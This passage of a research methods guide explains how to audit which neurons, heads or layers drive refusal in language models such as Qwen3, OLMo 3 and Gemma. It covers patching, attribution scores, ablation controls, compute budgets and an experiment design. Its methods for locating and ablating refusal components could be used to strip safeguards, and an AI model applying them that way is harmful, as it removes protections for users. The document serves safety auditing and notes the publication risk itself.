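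### Record the recipe and look for checkpoints

The auditor should first write down each training stage with its objective and data, and note what the developer hasn't documented. A label such as "reinforcement learning" is not enough, because models that share it can differ widely in safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 12 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. Five of the checkpoints came from reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, each with different training tasks. Their unsafe rates on the benchmark SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% to 55.7%, compared with 39.0% for the base model.

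Checkpoints from each stage can show when refusal appeared. OLMo 3 has an Instruct branch, which answers directly, and a Think branch, which reasons first. Their unsafe rates on the same benchmark were:

| Stage | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| After SFT | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| Final, after DPO and reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 7.6% |

Most of the drop in the unsafe rate came with SFT. DPO raised the rate in both branches, and reinforcement learning then lowered it again. The base model is therefore a better reference here than the SFT checkpoint for comparing activations. But *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes adding instructions and reasoning traces late in pretraining, so even this base model has seen some instruction data.

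### Check attention and feed-forward layers first

Ranking neurons won't help much if attention heads write most of the refusal signal. To check this, the auditor can take each layer's attention step and feed-forward step in turn, replace its output with the output from the harmless run, and measure how far the refusal score falls. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so this takes 72 patched runs per prompt, or 1,152 for 16 prompts. Exact patching is worth the extra computation here because gradient estimates for whole feed-forward layers had the wrong sign in several of the models that Nguyen and colleagues trained.

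The two prompts may have different numbers of tokens, especially after scrambling. Patching only at the template tokens after the user's message avoids this, but it misses what the feed-forward layers do at earlier positions. Self-repair can hide the effect of a single layer, so it makes sense to also patch all the attention outputs together and then all the feed-forward outputs together. This adds only 32 runs. The FFN/Skip ratio is even quicker, but it covers only the last layer and its published values are inconsistent.

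If attention turns out to matter most, there are few enough heads for the auditor to test each one exactly. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, so patching each one on 16 prompts takes about 18,400 forward passes.

### Run two scores on the same contrast

Perturbation probing and attribution patching are a good pair to start with. Both can be run on the same prompts, so that any difference between their lists of neurons must come from the scoring. They also fail in different ways, because only attribution patching is meant to count effects that pass through later layers. This recommendation is an inference, since neither Liu and colleagues nor Eswar and colleagues included attribution patching in their refusal comparisons. Integrated gradients (IG) is a tested alternative. When Liu and colleagues ablated 50 neurons, the ones chosen by IG had the largest effect on four of the six models.

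The plain gradient and raw activation size are weaker choices than a score that combines gradients and activations. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compared all three types of score, and its results support the combined one.

Suppose attribution patching and perturbation probing each select 50 neurons, and 20 are on both lists, so the union has 80. The auditor should separately ablate the union, the 20 shared neurons, and each set of 30 that only one method found. If ablating the 30 found only by attribution patching has a large effect on refusal, perturbation probing has missed neurons that contribute to it. The auditor should also compare the union with the top 80 neurons from each method, because ablating more neurons may have a larger effect regardless of the method.

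Averaging the two rankings is a less dependable way to combine methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, Eswar and colleagues averaged the ranks from LRP and IG, then zeroed the top-ranked rows. For criminal requests, this raised refusal to 94.8%, compared with 90.8% for LRP alone and 83.8% for IG alone. For legal requests, refusal reached only 38.2%, below both LRP (48.0%) and IG (54.0%).

The ablation should cover several set sizes, because 50 neurons may be too few. Liu and colleagues found a circuit of about 284 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, using the same measure that gave about 37 for Qwen3-4B.

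Eswar and colleagues recommend reporting whether the selected components are sufficient, whether they are specific, how much the intervention reduces general ability, and whether the result holds on other architectures. For an audit of one model, I would replace the test on other architectures with a test on held-out prompts from a different collection, and also report whether the components are necessary. The random controls should match the selected set layer by layer, and the auditor should report how much their effects vary.

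Detecting harmful answers and detecting refusals also require separate judges. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often Gemma-2-9B refused needlessly after SFT. Matching refusal phrases gave a rate of 36.0%, while a classifier that detects unsafe content gave 0.0%, because a needless refusal contains nothing unsafe.

A list of refusal neurons could help someone remove refusal, so the auditor should consider what to publish. Eswar and colleagues decided to withhold anything optimised to remove refusal and to release only models edited to refuse more.

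### The budget for Qwen3-4B

The table gives the number of passes for 350,208 neurons and 16 prompts.

| Procedure | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating every neuron separately | 5,603,328 | 0 |
| Perturbation probing | 32 | 0 |
| Gradient × activation | 16 | 16 |
| Attribution patching | 32 | 16 |
| IG with 20 steps | 320 | 320 |
| Validating one list | About 150 | 0 |

Perturbation probing and attribution patching can share their 32 forward passes, so running both adds only 16 backward passes to perturbation probing.

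If a forward pass takes 0.05 seconds, ablating every neuron takes about 78 hours and perturbation probing takes less than two seconds. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so IG would take about 48 seconds. For a model this small, computing time is a poor reason to choose perturbation probing over IG.

Checking a list of neurons takes much more computation than producing it. The validation figure includes 80 passes for ablation at five set sizes on 16 prompts, plus the passes for patching and restoration. Proper controls require more passes, starting with 160 to test ten random sets at one set size. Measuring the score on 200 held-out prompts adds another 1,000, because it is done under five conditions: no ablation, ablation of the selected set, and ablation of each of three random sets. Generating 60 tokens for each of those 200 prompts takes about 12,000 steps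 per condition, although each step takes less computation than a full pass because the model can reuse earlier results.

Memory matters more for large models. Liu and colleagues write that gradient methods need 32-bit numbers. With that and their threefold memory estimate, the GPU counts they give for a 72-billion-parameter model fit GPUs with 80 GB each:

- **Perturbation probing:** 72 billion weights at 2 bytes each take 144 GB, which fits on two GPUs.
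- **IG:** the same weights at 4 bytes each take 288 GB, and three times that is 864 GB, which needs 11.

With 16-bit weights and the same factor of three, IG would need only six GPUs. The factor may be too high, because attribution needs gradients for the activations but doesn't have to store gradients for the weights. The auditor could check on a smaller model whether 16-bit gradients give nearly the same ranking as 32-bit ones. For Qwen3-4B, even the higher estimate is about 48 GB, so both methods fit on one GPU.

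### First choices for particular models

| Situation | First choice | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model, enough memory | Perturbation probing with IG or attribution patching | First two tested separately on six models; attribution patching and both pairings inferred |
| Only quantised (heavily rounded) weights | Perturbation probing | Inferred from its use of forward passes only |
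| Unaligned checkpoint available | Activation change between checkpoints, then dynamic activation patching | Tested on three models with (IA)³; inferred for full fine-tuning |
| Attention carries refusal | Exact patching of heads | Tested on heads preselected by gradients; inferred for testing every head |
| Model reasons before answering | Attribution patching at several points in the reasoning | Inferred |
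| Normalisation after each step, as in Gemma | Attribution patching, then exact patching of a shortlist | Slope correction tested; better ablation results inferred |
| Mixture of experts | Exact patching of whole layers, then of experts | Inferred |

**Quantised weights** sometimes still allow gradient-based methods, since some software can pass gradients through 4-bit weights. If the full-precision model is available, the auditor could also rank neurons in it, then ablate them in the quantised version that people use.

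**Models that reason before answering** need testing in the mode users will run. Latif and colleagues switched Qwen3's thinking mode on and off without changing the weights. Thinking raised the rate of unsafe answers at all four sizes they tested, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% in Qwen3-1.7B and from 16.4% to 18.9% in Qwen3-4B. They also judged the reasoning separately from the answer, because a model can help with a harmful request in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer.

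The reasoning also makes it harder to match prompts. By the time the model starts its answer, it has written different text for the harmful and harmless requests, so a difference in activations may reflect that text. Supplying the same short reasoning in both runs would help, though the model might not have written it itself.

**Gemma models** give conflicting results. Liu and colleagues found that ablating any number of neurons left the refusal score unchanged in Gemma-2-9B, and that ablation also had no effect in a Gemma 4 model. They suggest that in Gemma 2, attention cancels the feed-forward signal before it reaches the output. But when Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Gemma-2-9B with SFT or ORPO, patching whole feed-forward layers had large effects. The two studies used different fine-tuning and different interventions, and either difference could explain the conflict.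 An auditor who finds no effective neurons in a Gemma model should patch whole feed-forward layers before concluding that those layers don't matter. Nguyen and colleagues left out one small Gemma 4 model because each layer receives its own token embeddings, which breaks standard patching code.

**Mixture-of-experts models** replace each feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Neither Eswar and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues included these models. If the router sends the harmful prompt to one expert and the harmless prompt to another, a neuron may have an activation in only one run. Treating the missing activation as zero would mix the effect of routing with the neuron's own response. Gradients also don't capture what would happen if the router chose different experts. One solution is to force both runs to use the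 same experts, score the neurons, and measure the effect of routing separately.

### Signs of a wrong result

If ablation raises the refusal score, the list probably contains neurons that suppress refusal, or the code has a sign error. Ablating the neurons predicted to promote refusal separately from those predicted to suppress it should show which explanation is right.

If random neurons from the same layers have as much effect as the selected ones, the method may have found the right layers but not the right neurons, or the intervention may have damaged the model in general. Intervening on fewer neurons and testing the model on ordinary text would help to distinguish these cases.

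A ranking can be stable even if ablating its top neurons doesn't change the behaviour. Liu and colleagues ranked neurons for eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B, and ablating the top neurons had no effect on six of them, including factual recall and the choice of language. Removing 200 neurons for factual recall changed at most one of 16 answers. These neurons may respond to the change in the prompt without causing the behaviour, or other components may compensate when they are removed. Repeating the search with the first set held at its average values would test whether other components compensate.

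If the effect disappears on new prompts, the method has probably found neurons that respond to the topic or wording of the original prompts. This may have happened with the ten highest-ranked neurons in Qwen3-4B, which had almost no effect on held-out prompts. Drawing the original prompts from several collections and keeping the neurons that recur across them should make the list more reliable.

### An experiment to separate recipe from model family

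Researchers would need to apply the same recipes to several base models to find out whether the fine-tuning recipe determines which method works best. Each base model would go through SFT, then one copy would stop there, another would continue with DPO and a third with online reinforcement learning. I would add distillation as a fourth recipe, because the only model on which perturbation probing clearly worked best had been distilled. Four base models, four recipes and three random seeds would give 48 models.

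Researchers would run the same scores on each model and ablate the same number of neurons, with layer-matched controls and held-out prompts. Let $D$ be the percentage drop in the refusal score with perturbation probing's neurons minus the drop with IG's. A simple model of the results is

$$D_{brs}=\mu+B_b+R_r+(BR)_{br}+\varepsilon_{brs}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $B$ is the effect of the base model $b$, $R$ is the effect of the recipe $r$, $BR$ is their interaction and $\varepsilon$ is the variation between seeds $s$. These hypothetical values of $D$ show what two simple explanations predict:

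| Base model | Recipe decides: DPO | Recipe decides: online RL | Base decides: DPO | Base decides: online RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −8 | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Llama | −8 | +8 | −8 | −8 |

A large interaction would mean that neither the recipe nor the base model is enough to predict the winner.

Online reinforcement learning is the hardest recipe to match on training data, because the model generates its own training answers. Researchers could save those answers with their rewards and use them to train another copy of the model with DPO. Both models would then learn from the same text, though only the online model would have generated it during training. Researchers should also compare checkpoints that refuse at similar rates, so that they don't mistake a stronger training effect for a different mechanism.

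"Base model" covers pretraining data as well as architecture. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes models that had different final stretches of pretraining and then received identical SFT and DPO, with three seeds. Their refusal behaviour still differed. The experiment should therefore include at least two base models with the same architecture and different pretraining data.

A first attempt takes less compute with public checkpoints. The Tülu 3 series includes checkpoints of Llama 3.1 from separate stages of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), OLMo 2 follows an adapted version of the same recipe, so comparing the two series would change the base model while keeping the recipe similar. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses four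 public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, from the base to the final model. OLMo 3 is the most complete series. Ettinger and colleagues released its data and intermediate checkpoints for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) used four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model to trace another behaviour through training.

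These series can't replace the full experiment. Their reinforcement-learning checkpoints have usually been through SFT and DPO first, so the effects of the stages are hard to separate. RLVR also differs from RLHF because much of its reward comes from checkable answers instead of human preferences. OLMo 2's developers built separate preference data for each model size, so even two sizes didn't receive exactly the same recipe.
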